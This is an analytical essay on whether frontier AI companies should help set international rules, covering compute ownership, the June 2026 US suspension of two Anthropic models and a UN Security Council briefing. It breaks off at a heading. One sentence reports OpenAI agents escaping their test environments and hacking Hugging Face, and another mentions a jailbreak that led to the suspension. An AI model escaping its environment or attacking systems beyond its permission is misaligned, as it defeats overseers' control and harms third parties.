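# Frontier AI companies as participants in international rule-setting

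## The claim that AI companies should help make international rules

On 9 November 2026, heads of government and chief executives of AI companies signed the same text on AI safety at a meeting in Paris, which many joined by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France and the Netherlands among the government signatories, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies.

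States have mostly made international rules. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then use their own laws to make companies comply. A few AI companies now take part before governments reach that last step. Their leaders speak at summits, and the companies endorse pledges that governments announce and have signed one document directly, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Supporters think that no rule for advanced AI can work without the few firms that build it. Opponents think that a company able to do large-scale harm should be subject to the rules and should not help make them.

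### Frontier AI and its builders

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Because one general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes in a bank's code, a rule about the model affects all of those uses. A model leaves the category when better ones appear, even though the model itself hasn't changed, so anyone who writes rules for the frontier needs fairly recent knowledge of what the newest models can do.

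Few companies work at this level. When the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had lunch with AI executives in June 2026, SecurityWeek described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as three of the most powerful AI companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Meta and Microsoft in the United States, Mistral AI in France and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek also develop large models.

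### How an international rule comes about

*Rule-setting* covers all the stages by which a rule comes to apply: setting the agenda, drafting, adopting, implementing and verifying. For a rule that outsiders must test a model before its release, somebody first has to get testing onto the agenda of a meeting. Drafters then choose the words, which affect how much the rule requires. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission, asks companies to give evaluators "sufficient access"; whoever defines "sufficient" decides how deep the testing goes. Governments adopt the rule by signature or vote. The company implements it by letting the testers in, and someone then verifies that the tests took place and that the company released the same model the testers saw. The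 company has to take part in implementing the rule, but whether it should take part in any other stage is disputed.

Rules also differ in legal force. *Hard law*, such as a treaty or statute, creates legal duties, while *soft law*, such as declarations, codes and pledges, creates only expectations. Almost all global norms on AI are soft, as Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI. Most of the hard rules come from states and regional bodies, above all the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Chesterman does not consider soft law a failure in itself. He argues that human rights norms grew largely because their founders deliberately sought wide participation before deep obligations.

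The forum where a rule is made affects who can commit to following it. A *multilateral forum* is one whose members are states, such as the UN General Assembly. In a *multistakeholder forum*, companies, civil society or experts take part alongside states. Chesterman gives a multilateral example, the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which UN member states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law by 2030 but merely "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. A government can make commitments for itself but not for a company, so it has to pass a domestic law or persuade the company to make its own commitment.

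Much of the recent diplomacy on AI has taken place at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first, on safety, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. At the second, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, companies made written safety pledges. The third was in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift there from safety towards "action", meaning AI adoption. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, fifty-eight countries backed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The fourth and largest summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported that it drew hundreds of thousands of people over six days.

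The New Delhi summit included both kinds of forum. Its declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), was made on behalf of participants from "countries and international organizations". Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, reports 91 endorsements. The companies had a separate document, which Fortune (2026) described as a set of voluntary commitments that the Indian government announced and leading frontier companies endorsed. Nine months later, in Paris, governments and companies put their names to the same text.

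### The argument in four premises

A *seat* is a recognised place in rule-setting, and it may carry a right to speak, to draft, to sign or to vote. The argument for giving companies seats goes like this:

1. Rules for frontier AI work only if those who control the capability apply them.
2. That control lies with a few companies more than with states.
3. Companies apply rules better, and the rules themselves are better, when companies have a seat.
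4. These gains outweigh the risk that companies bend the rules in their own favour.

So companies should have seats where international rules for frontier AI take shape.

The argument is that AI companies' participation would lead to better international rules, not that companies deserve to participate or have a right to. If their participation made the rules worse, the argument would not support including them. This is a strength, because every step can be tested against evidence.

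Premise 1 looks close to a truism. A ban on releasing untested models has an effect only if the people able to release them hold back. But they might hold back because they agreed to the ban or because a court would fine them, and premise 1 allows for either. Restaurants, for example, apply hygiene rules they did not help write. The need for companies to apply the rules therefore doesn't by itself give them a claim to write them, and someone who thinks states can compel the companies will accept premise 1 without granting that claim. However, states find it harder to compel companies abroad than at home. A government that wants to bind a foreign developer must either act through its own market or rely on the developer's *home state*, the state where the company is based or incorporated and whose law applies to it first.

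Premise 2 concerns who the *capability holders* are, meaning the actors able to decide whether to build, release, change or shut down a frontier model. Chesterman largely identifies them as the companies. He writes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic held back what it called its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access to around forty technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today criticized the arrangement, stressing that the company chose who got access without any government mandate or international oversight.

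Yet in June of the same year, a US government directive forced Anthropic to take two newer models offline. SecurityWeek reported that the company complied but disputed that the step was warranted. It is hard to say that a company alone controls a model its government can order off the market, and Chesterman does not say so. States keep formidable powers over markets, strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and the firms themselves, though they use those powers unevenly. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce the rule that contained them. States also differ in how much power they have over a given company. The US government could act against Anthropic directly, while most of the governments that signed the Finnish-published statement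 could at best have closed their own markets to its models. Premise 2 may therefore be roughly true for Kenya or Norway and doubtful for the United States. That is a problem for an argument about international rules, because all three countries have a claim to take part in making them.

Premise 3 combines a claim about motive with a claim about knowledge. The first is that companies follow rules more faithfully when they helped write them. The second is that companies know things about their models that officials do not, so rules written with them fit the technology better. Either claim can be true without the other. A company might supply excellent information and later ignore the rule, or it might comply perfectly with a rule that requires nothing it wasn't already doing. In the second case the rule would have achieved very little, so a compliance rate is informative only alongside a measure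 of how much the rule requires companies to change.

Premise 3 also depends on what company participation is compared with. A rule that companies help write may well be better than no rule, but the relevant alternative will often be a rule that governments write after hearing companies as witnesses or legally requiring them to disclose what they know. The argument doesn't establish how much participation would add to that. It could add little if hearings and disclosure duties bring in most of the companies' knowledge, or a lot if companies reveal more, or comply more, when they help write the rule.

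The risk is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. It can do this through a bad clause or, less visibly, by keeping a subject off the agenda. Chesterman observes that technology companies have increasingly accepted the need for some regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice, which is roughly the behaviour one would worry about in a company helping to write the rules. Premise 4 requires weighing this risk against the gains, and the answer probably varies with the kind of seat. A right to speak brings in most of a company's knowledge at fairly low risk, while a right to vote adds little more knowledge but a lot of influence. "Companies should have seats" therefore covers several conclusions, and the argument could succeed for one kind of seat and fail for the other.

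### The rival principle

Many people reject the conclusion for reasons that depend little on whether the four premises hold. They think a say in a rule belongs to the people it affects and the governments answerable to them, and that the power to cause harm brings duties but no right to a vote. The owner of a chemical plant can poison a river, but nobody infers that the owner should vote on the discharge limits. The people downstream have a better claim to that vote, and the owner's power is the reason for having limits at all. On this view, premise 2 supports the opposite conclusion, because the more control a company has over a dangerous AI capability, the heavier its duties should be and the more reason there is to keep it from writing them.

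Several prominent figures have supported the principle that governments should lead in making rules for AI. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a statement from The Elders signed in March by former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI figures, starts from the idea that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens. It calls on governments to use their power in their people's interests. The September statement on the Finnish president's website, which only political leaders signed, would have companies develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment. Governments and regional organisations would coordinate standards, and UN member states would explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Sam Altman, the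 head of OpenAI, has expressed a similar view, though one that still leaves companies a role. Newsday (2026) reported that he told G7 leaders in June, at a lunch with more than a dozen AI bosses, that people, democratic institutions and society as a whole must shape the technology's future, and "not just" the companies.

Some governments have not committed to either side. Leaders or ministers from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the September statement, and all five countries joined companies in signing the Paris text in November.

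The rival principle also has problems. Forums made up only of states often leave out most of the people their rules affect. In 2024 a UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was principal researcher, found that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred were party to none. Some governments that do attend are not meaningfully accountable to their people. One might also object that the principle gives companies a say, since the rules affect them, their staff and their investors. The natural reply is that governments already represent these people, and a separate company seat would represent them twice. This *double representation*, in which a state gains weight because its companies sit in the same forum as its own delegates, would favour the few states that have frontier companies.

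The harder problem is that, in practice, the affected governments may agree on a strict rule that the companies' home states decline to enact. The principle then gives a say to people who have no way to put the rule into effect, and premise 1 regains some force. A defender of the principle can answer that this is a reason to press the home states, not to let the companies help write the rules. That answer depends largely on whether such pressure works.

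The two positions overlap. The rival principle allows companies to be heard as witnesses, and the argument for seats does not require that they vote. The remaining disagreement is over drafting, signing and voting, and it depends on the separate premises. Premise 1 depends partly on whether international law can bind companies directly, because that determines how far rules can reach companies that never agreed to them. Premise 2 depends on who holds frontier capability and whether diplomats already treat technology companies as sovereigns. The Seoul pledges and the jointly signed texts are early tests of premise 3, which also depends on what companies know that governments do not and on whether firms comply better with rules they helped write. Premise 4 depends on evidence of capture, on what happens when a company is also its state's national champion, and on whether a forum can be designed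 to keep the gains while limiting the danger. The conclusion depends on what is meant by a seat, since that determines what companies would be getting.

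## Who holds frontier AI capability: firms, states or both

Whether premise 2 is right that a few companies control frontier AI more than states do depends on what counts as control. Control includes at least five powers: building a model, releasing it, copying it, denying particular users access to it, and stopping it. An actor can have some of these without the others. Norway has no company that builds frontier models, but its government could ban a model within the country. A company that trains its model on rented computers can lose the use of that model if the owner of the computers cuts off the company's access.

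Each power also depends on inputs. Training a model takes specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity, money and skilled staff. Training produces the model's weights, which anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run. The company also needs legal permission, which in most places has meant only that nobody has forbidden it.

Building a frontier model requires all of these inputs at once, but an actor who controls just one of them can often prevent it, so far more actors can block a frontier model than can make one. I suspect much of the disagreement about who "really" holds the capability arises because some people count only the handful of companies that can build a model, while others also count the chip designers, cloud providers and at least one government that can block one.

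A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells only access can withdraw the model whenever it likes. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It isn't clear that governments gain the control the company gives up, and once enough people have a copy, perhaps no one can stop the model. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

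### Who owns the inputs

Computing power is the best-measured input to AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, found that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines. Their capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These ownership figures come from Epoch AI's count of chips, which misses some owners.

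OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five, and rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. So a company may decide what its model will be like but depend on competitors for the machines that run it. These companies can block each other, although Premise 2 treats "a few companies" as one holder.

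China's companies have much less computing power than American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI data centres. The estimate is based on Huawei's chip sales and on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which limits how much electricity the computers can use. It puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the American chip that researchers use as a common unit, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times the central estimate and eight times the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early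 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

Chinese developers could spread their work over many smaller data centres, so comparing two sites doesn't show how the two countries compare. But they would still need the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and think US export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. The US government owns few of the world's AI chips, but its rules affect how many a Chinese company can make or buy. The Chinese government is better placed on energy. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help narrow the gap.

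Money and staff have been moving towards AI companies for years. Chesterman (2025) notes in the working-paper version of *Silicon Sovereigns* that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Spending has since grown much larger. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

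Europe and the Gulf are harder to place because many of their largest projects in Epoch AI's data are still plans. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. France and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest in a one-gigawatt campus in France that would use Nvidia chips and have Mistral as a user. The European Union's main strength is its market. The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to that market since August.

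The table lists the main holders of each power and input. It simplifies, especially for the Gulf, where governments differ and the line between state and company is often unclear.

| Power or input | United States | China | European Union | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Companies | Companies, with limited chips | A few companies, such as Mistral | State-backed groups, often with US partners |
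| Release | Companies, with government vetting of some models since June 2026 | Companies, under state supervision | Companies, subject to the Commission | Mostly foreign developers |
| Copy (model weights) | Developers; anyone, once the weights are public | Anyone, for the leading open models | Developers; anyone, once the weights are public | Foreign developers; anyone, once the weights are public |
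| Deny access | Companies and the federal government | Companies and the state | Companies; the Commission, within the EU | Foreign developers; governments, at home |
| Stop | The developer, or the government through it | The developer, or the state through it | Same for European developers; market bans for foreign ones | Mostly bans at home |
| Chips | US designers, under federal export controls | Huawei and others, held back by US controls | Mostly US suppliers | US suppliers, under US export controls |
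| Data centres | Companies | Companies | Companies, some with public money | State-backed groups and US companies |
| Energy | Utilities and companies | Largely the state | Utilities under national regulators | Largely the state |
| Money | Company revenue and private investors | Companies and the state | Private and public investors, some from the Gulf | Largely state funds |
| Skilled staff | Companies | Companies | Companies and universities | Local groups and foreign partners |
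| Legal permission | Federal and state governments | Central government | EU and member states | National governments |

### Chesterman's argument

Chesterman argues that companies make many of the decisive choices and that the authority of states no longer matches the most important sources of power. His October 2026 essay lists the bottlenecks in frontier AI as computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. He describes them as concentrated in a few firms, which are based in a few countries and answer to "a handful of men". States and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them for a common purpose.

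The published version of *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) puts the point more strongly. Chesterman suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South, as writers on AI usually have it. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. When governments took technology companies to court under existing laws, the companies' lawyers badly outmatched theirs. Chesterman compares the companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army, though he grants that today's firms do not have that much economic or military power.

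I find the evidence that companies build frontier AI persuasive, but the evidence that governments can't stop them much less so. Industry releases nearly all the important models, but this doesn't show whether a government could prevent it. A government that has never tried to stop a company may lack the power, or may only lack the will, perhaps because it fears losing an economic race. Chesterman's own examples include China, which had both. Between 2020 and 2023, Chesterman writes, it broke up some of its technology companies, splitting Alibaba into six entities and accepting enormous losses in share value. The East India Company also weakens the case that governments can't stop companies, since the British state took over its rule in India in 1858.

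When *Silicon Sovereigns* appeared in January 2026, the US government had not yet tried to stop a frontier model. Five months later it did.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, and Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone, arguing that the order's scope left it no other choice.

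The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had neither run a formal test nor agreed on a threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It added that the jailbreak report had apparently come from Amazon, which rents Anthropic much of its computing power.

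The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The models returned with a new classifier that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws. Anthropic had strengthened its safety systems while working with regulators, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala). The department still had not given its reasons, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

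The US government can quickly stop an American company's model. After one letter on a Friday evening, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the government worked through the company. Anthropic's staff turned the models off, and Anthropic, which knew how its safeguards worked, built the new classifier. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts.

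Customers outside the United States lost access to the models because of a decision that the US government made and the company carried out. Their own governments had no say in either step. If those governments want to influence frontier AI, persuading the company will not be enough, because its home government can overrule it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later the administration got a similar result by asking. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

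AI companies had previously decided for themselves which companies and institutions could have their newest models. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did so with its cybersecurity model, through a group called Daybreak. By July the Trump administration was making that decision, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. ChinaTechNews republished the CNBC report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

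The administration then finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not determine, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A company that promised a foreign government early access for testing might therefore need the US government's consent to provide it.

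OpenAI probably had the legal right to refuse the request. The executive order behind the framework created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory scheme without some basis in statute. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight, which showed what else the government could do, so its choice was not entirely free. A request also gives the government an advantage over an order, because a company that has agreed to something has very little to challenge in court. I would therefore count control over model release in the United States as shared between companies and the government since June 2026, although nobody has set out in writing how it is divided.

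This power is limited abroad. The framework leaves out open models and depends on developers' cooperation, so it does little about Chinese laboratories, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) observed. Washington can restrict the chips they buy, but it cannot expect them to respond to a request to delay a release. The remaining option is diplomacy with Beijing. A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident, and the company running the model will usually know first. Any understanding between the two governments on AI incidents will therefore depend on what companies tell them, whether or not the companies helped negotiate it.

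### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has also refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its Claude models, seeking assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets officials keep a supplier's products out of defence work. Zafar points out that the June export controls came after this designation. In Transformer's view, the bad relationship made it hard to tell whether the government imposed the controls out of concern for safety or dislike of the company.

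In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

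The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This bears directly on premise 2, because it implies that the Pentagon could buy Claude and still not fully control it, since the developer kept the ability to change how it behaves. Although the government was trying to exclude Anthropic, its argument is among the clearest statements in the debate supporting the companies' importance.

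The case also shows the limits of a company's power to refuse. Anthropic could set terms for the use of its model, but it could not make the government keep it as an acceptable supplier. Because it lacks a state's powers, it had to seek relief from a court, which is itself a public institution.

### If a company refused to stop

In June, Anthropic obeyed a US government order within hours. Suppose instead that the government orders an American developer to halt access to a model, for Americans as well as foreigners, and the company refuses.

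If a government ordered a company to shut down a model, the company would have the advantage on the first day, because its engineers hold the passwords and the model keeps running until somebody acts. Officials would probably go to the owners of the data centres. A developer that rents from Amazon or Google could lose most of its computers in an afternoon, because a cloud provider has little reason to break the law for a tenant. A developer that owns its machines is harder to reach, and the government might have to cut the electricity or send officers to the site. Halting a training run is even harder, because outsiders may not know whether it has stopped, or that the model exists. The company can ask a judge to suspend the order. It could also publish the weights, which nobody could undo, but the threat is not very credible because publishing would give away the company's most valuable asset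 and invite prosecution.

Over the first month the conflict moves to the courts. The June order rested on export-control law and applied to foreign nationals. A halt for everyone would probably need another legal basis, which the government might not have. The company could also invoke the right to free speech. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. That uncertainty gives the company something to bargain with. Meanwhile the government could cancel contracts and bar foreign employees from working on the model. Customers would begin to leave for a more reliable supplier, which would hurt the company, but some of them would be banks, hospitals and public agencies, whose complaints would hurt the government. I expect the two sides would settle at about this point. The real dispute in June, in which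 the company complied from the start, lasted eighteen days.

If a conflict between a company and its home state lasts more than a year, a determined state should win. Congress can grant any legal authority the government lacked. Prosecutors can charge executives, and a legislature willing to accept the consequences can break up the company. The company might try to move abroad, but it would need a new supply of advanced chips, and the obvious destinations in the Gulf depend on American chips. It would also have to persuade several thousand people to relocate.

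The word "determined" matters here. Chesterman observes that technology companies have made vast parts of the economy dependent on their success, and a government that fears a stock-market crash may give up before the year is out. The company would then have won without holding any power the state lacked.

Whether a company obeys an order to halt a training run depends partly on which state gives it. In China, a company that had watched Beijing dismantle Alibaba would be unlikely to refuse, and the question hardly arises for state-owned developers. If Norway gave the order to an American developer, the company could ignore it everywhere outside Norway. The Norwegian government could block the service and fine a local subsidiary, but it could not halt a training run in Tennessee. The European Union could threaten the company with the loss of a much larger market, which might change its mind,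 but the decision would still be the company's.

### Which powers are private, public and shared

On this evidence, companies hold most of the power to build and change models. They choose what to train and design the safeguards, and no government in these cases took over that work. Governments grant legal permission and control chip exports. In the United States, companies and the government have shared control over release and access since June 2026, under arrangements that the public cannot read. The home state can order a model stopped, but it needs the developer, or the owner of the developer's computers, to carry out the order. Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can reliably stop the model.

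Premise 2 is therefore too strong. It holds for most governments, which neither host a frontier developer nor control a scarce input, but not for the United States and China, where most of the companies are. This weakens the argument for giving companies seats. If seats should go to whoever can make a rule work, the home states have at least as good a claim as the companies, because a developer that signs a rule may be unable to follow it if its own government objects. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not have kept a promise to give a foreign laboratory access to Fable 5.

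## What a seat can mean: from invited speaker to voting member

If companies and their home states share control over frontier AI, an international forum might sensibly give a company some role, but a smaller one than it gives a state. The table lists seven forms of participation, roughly from weakest to strongest. Because most of the AI examples are soft law, a party counts as bound if others expect it to comply, even without a legal duty.

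| Form | Who speaks | Who drafts | Who decides | Who is bound | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted party | The company, when officials ask | Officials | Governments | Whoever the rule covers | AI executives at the G7 lunch in Evian, June 2026 |
| Invited speaker | The company, for one meeting | Members | Members | Whoever the decision covers | UN Security Council, September 2026 |
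| Observer | The company, within limits that members set | Members | Members | Members that accept the text | Industry representatives at the Council of Europe's AI treaty talks |
| Author of its own pledge | The company | The company, often with a host government | The company | The company | Seoul, May 2024 |
| Co-signatory with states | Companies and states | Varies | Each signatory, for itself | Every signatory | Paris, November 2026 |
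| Co-drafter | Companies and members | Companies and members | Members | Whoever adopts the text | Technical standards; none for a treaty |
| Voting member | Companies and states | Companies and states | Companies and states | Whoever the rule covers | None in a forum of states |

The order is only rough. A company that writes its own pledge controls the whole text, but the pledge binds nobody else. A company that wanted to affect a treaty might well prefer to be an observer, which has no control over the text but can attend meeting after meeting and learn which wording governments are about to accept. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, let industry representatives observe the talks on the AI treaty it opened for signature in 2024, but states reserved the drafting group for themselves.

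A company can also sign a text that it had no part in writing, or help write one that only others adopt. Employees of technology companies sit on the committees that draft AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization, including a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. National standards bodies then vote on the drafts. Full voting membership is found only outside AI, for example in the International Labour Organization, where employers' delegates vote alongside governments.

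Some arrangements don't fit any row. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a 39-member advisory body on AI whose members included technology executives, officials and academics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. The executives helped write recommendations that no state had to accept. The law professor Daugirdas points out in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private actors have also attended international organisations as representatives of member states. Formally, such a delegate is part of a government's team, and the company has no seat.

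### How outsiders get into the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen member states, five of which are permanent and have a veto. Rule 39 of its rules of procedure allows it to invite UN staff, or other people it considers competent, to supply information or other help with a matter before it. A separate rule allows states that are not on the Council to join a discussion but not to vote.

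In practice the invitation takes a few seconds. At the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the president proposed the invitations, heard no objection and declared the matter decided, according to the United Nations transcript. If a member objects, the Council can vote. The vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it, and the invitation needs the support of nine of the fifteen members. Keeping a company out therefore takes at least seven members.

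An invited speaker can address the meeting and answer questions but cannot propose a draft or vote. An invitation to one meeting gives no right to attend the next. The speaker also takes on no duties, so a chief executive can tell the Council that companies should accept outside testing without committing their own company to it.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

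Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Council first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, followed. The choice of companies was a pointed reference to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face.

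The three executives asked for different things, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported:

- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
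- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, common testing standards, and a notification system for serious incidents.
- Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He warned of an "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and called for more use of open-source AI.

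None of these requests was obviously self-serving, and verification could be a burden on Anthropic. But each request also suited the company that made it, or at least did it little harm. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and a duty to publish agent traces would probably burden its larger rivals more. Amodei also used some of his time to describe a discovery in molecular biology that Anthropic had announced. Companies can use a briefing partly as advertising, and the Council had only one scientist to balance the three chief executives among its outside speakers.

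Altman repeated the position he had taken at the G7 lunch in June. He said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must shape them (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

The governments then disagreed about whether there should be international rules at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to decide on controls at national level and said international dialogue must be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.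 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave development and security equal weight and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, the latter according to Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026). China called for shared global governance.

The American and Russian objections have different consequences for companies. Russia's position would allow international talks but keep companies out of them. The United States does not particularly object to companies taking part, but a seat is worth very little if governments make no international rules. An executive who wanted binding common standards would have needed to persuade the United States to accept such rules before dealing with Russia's objection to companies.

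### The Chinese companies that did not speak

The day before the meeting, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report, based on two sources, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would brief the Council too. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were expected to speak. The Chinese experts Zhang interviewed welcomed this as recognition that AI governance needs all the major technology players.

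Neither Chinese company seems to have spoken. 尚 and 谭 name four invited speakers, Bengio and the heads of three American companies, and a Chinese state agency would have had good reason to mention a Chinese one. The invitations were probably real, since several outlets reported them, but it is not publicly known why neither company spoke. The companies may have declined, their government may have preferred to be the only one speaking for China, or journalists may at first have mistaken an invitation to attend for an invitation to speak.

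All three companies the Council heard from were American, although many of the leading open models are Chinese. The US government also had its own seat. It disagreed with the executives on much of the substance, so they did not simply reinforce its position, but other governments could still reasonably object to the balance of speakers.

### Earlier briefings

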